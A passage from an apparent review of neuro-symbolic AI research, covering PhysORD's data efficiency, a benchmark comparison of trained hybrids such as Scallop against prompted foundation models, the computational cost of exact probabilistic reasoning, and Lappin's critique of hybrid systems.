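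The claim that PhysORD matches its rival with 1% of the data is nearly right. Trained on only five recorded drives, PhysORD had an error of 1.433, compared with 1.370 for the rival trained on all the data. When the rival was trained on 1% of the data, its error rose almost sixfold. The saving in training time comes from a separate comparison, in which PhysORD reached the rival's best result in 0.17% of the time.

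Zhao and colleagues also tested what each part contributed. Removing the equations raised the error from 0.73 to 18.4, though the remaining networks were tiny and designed to work with equations. Keeping the equations but replacing the network with a simpler formula for the forces gave an error of 1.39, about as bad as the rival's. The low error therefore depended on both the physics and the learned estimates.

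This is good evidence that known laws save data when data are scarce. It is little evidence on whether hybrids can replace foundation models, because both models were tiny. Chinchilla has about 12 million times as many parameters as PhysORD. Velasquez and colleagues' other figures use different baselines. One system that learned to recognise new objects from a few examples was about 95% smaller than the best purely neural model and performed 2% better. The small common-sense model derived from GPT-3 and Ctrl-G both need an already trained large language model, as Velasquez and colleagues acknowledge, so their size does not reflect most of the resources originally used.

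### Training a hybrid or prompting one

A hybrid doesn't need a specially trained network if a general model can already recognise the symbols. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of hybrid. In the first, methods such as Scallop and ISED train a network together with a symbolic program, using only the program's final answers. In the second, a foundation model identifies the symbols without further training and passes them to a program. Because both kinds include a program, the study tests the value of the training but not of the program.

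In the five benchmarks, a system must add five handwritten digits, work out the result of a handwritten calculation, identify the relationship between two people in a story, answer questions about a picture of coloured objects, and identify a plant's species from its leaf. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL as examples of prompted models.

| Benchmark | Best trained hybrid | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B | Best prompted model |
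|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of digits | 97.5 | 7.5 | 59.5 | 79.0 | 86.0 (GPT-4o) |
| Calculation | 96.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 25.0 | 71.0 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Family relationships | 40.0 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 (Qwen 72B) |
| Objects | 75.0 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 (Qwen 72B) |
| Leaves | 82.3 | 21.5 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 50.9 (GPT-4o) |

Prompted models won on two benchmarks and lost on three. Larger Qwen models did better on all five, but size helped less consistently in other families. On the leaves benchmark, Llama 3.2's score fell from 25.5% with 11 billion parameters to 17.8% with 90 billion.

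A small difference in how accurately systems read symbols can produce a large difference in how accurately they answer. If errors on the five digits are independent and never cancel out, Scallop's 97.5% accuracy on sums corresponds to reading 99.5% of digits correctly, and GPT-4o's 86% corresponds to about 97%. Stein and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well have closed more of the gap.

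Some of the trained hybrids' advantage came from wrong symbols. Stein and colleagues looked at questions that Scallop answered correctly and a prompted Gemini model did not. Scallop had the right symbols for 14% of these questions on the object benchmark and for none on the family relationships benchmark. In one story, it invented the fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son, which happened to lead to the right answer. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, although here the program was imperfect and sometimes needed wrong symbols to reach the right answer.

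The evidence on leaves is weaker. Ten people judged Scallop's descriptions when it disagreed with Gemini, and they rejected 59% of those of leaf edges and 60% of those of shape. They agreed so little about texture that the pictures probably don't show it clearly. Trained hybrids were also more sensitive than prompting to slight noise in the pictures, losing 21 percentage points on handwritten calculations while prompting lost six.

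Larger foundation models may therefore help with one weakness of hybrid systems, which is that a network trained only on final answers can learn almost any meaning for "red light" that fits those answers. A foundation model has already learned the phrase from a vast number of captions. It still benefits from a program. On family relationships, Gemini's accuracy without a program fell behind as the questions required more steps, while the version with a program stayed accurate. But someone has to write the program, and Stein and colleagues regard choosing the symbols and the program automatically as the main unsolved problem. Prompting also takes a lot of computing power, since a hospital would have to run a model with billions of parameters for every patient.

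### Why exact reasoning is slow

Training a hybrid system on final answers often requires computing the exact probability of an answer by summing over every combination of symbols that leads to it. Five digits have 100,000 combinations, but adding the digits doesn't require going through them all. A program can add one digit at a time and keep only the probability of each possible running total, which takes 940 multiplications.

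Software can convert a rule into an arithmetic circuit, which reuses partial results in a similar way. But many rules have no such structure, and the circuit can grow exponentially with the size of the rule. Forty yes-or-no facts have about 1.1 trillion combinations. Marra and colleagues note that this calculation, called weighted model counting, is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any logical formula. No known method does that quickly in every case.

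They describe several ways to avoid the full calculation:

- **Sampling.** The program examines a random selection of combinations and adjusts their weights to estimate the total.
- **Narrowing bounds.** The program keeps a lower and an upper limit on the probability and stops when they are close enough. If a hospital issues warnings at 10% and the limits are 2% and 6%, it needs no further precision.
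- **Local calculations.** Training looks at how well each symbol can be predicted from the others instead of considering all combinations at once. Researchers have used this for protein design, with several thousand interacting amino acids.
- **Imitation.** A neural network learns to predict the result of the calculation. This is fast, but developers have to check how accurate it is, and it puts another opaque component where the exact reasoning used to be.

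Hardware is another obstacle. Graphics chips are built for large, regular calculations, but logical reasoning accesses memory irregularly. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *REASON* that multiplying matrices used 97% of a graphics chip's computing capacity, while logic used 15%. Across six hybrid systems, the symbolic and probabilistic steps took between 35% and 64% of the running time. In AlphaGeometry, they accounted for 64% of the time but only 19% of the arithmetic.

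A model with few parameters can therefore still be slow. Ctrl-G, despite its modest size, takes more than five minutes per task on a desktop graphics chip, according to Wan and colleagues. Their specialised chip design ran hybrid workloads 12 to 50 times faster than existing desktop and portable chips, and finished a task in 0.8 seconds. Faster hardware doesn't stop the work from growing exponentially, though. If every extra yes-or-no fact doubles the work, a chip 50 times faster can handle only five or six more facts in the same time.

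### Are the gains from added symbols real?

The computational linguist Shalom Lappin has questioned how much symbols contribute to hybrid systems. His *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI* (2025) distinguishes "injective" hybrids, which put symbols into a network's design or training data, from "federative" ones, which keep the network and the reasoning program separate. He argues that injective hybrids have generally brought only small gains, which tend to shrink as the ordinary network gets more data.

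Much of his evidence concerns grammar. Adding sentence structure to the language models BERT and RoBERTa usually improved their scores by 1% to 2%, and by 2% to 5% on one task with unfamiliar kinds of text. He also criticises a study of diabetes diagnosis that compared a network containing logical rules with traditional methods but not with the same network without the rules, so it can't show what the rules contributed. He doubts the promised transparency too, because the enriched networks process information in the same opaque way.

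Some of the results are more impressive than Lappin suggests. In one of his examples, expert knowledge about brain aneurysms raised the overlap between a network's outline and the correct one from 0.916 to 0.968. This removed about 60% of the remaining error, though he counts it as a small gain.

The kind of knowledge added to a model probably matters as well. BERT can learn a lot of grammar from ordinary text, so adding a diagram of each sentence may give it little new information. The case for adding physical symmetries is stronger, since their advantage grew with computation in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's tests. The digit rule that Xu and colleagues added fits Lappin's account better, because its benefit disappeared once every picture had a label.

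Lappin is more hopeful about federative hybrids. One system learned to recognise valid sudoku grids from pictures with much less data than ordinary networks, and performed better when the pictures were rotated. In another study, GPT-4o solved three kinds of difficult optimisation problem much better when it could pass them to a solver, although Llama 3.1 70B did not do well with one. Lappin calls the superiority of federative hybrids a conjecture and wants more tests that compare current models with and without the symbolic part. PhysORD could support the conjecture, because its equations stay outside the networks.

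However, keeping the parts separate is not enough. Scallop also has a network that passes symbols to an independent program, yet its symbols were often wrong when its answers were right. The network learned the symbols only from the program's final answers, so nothing in its training rewarded correct symbols.
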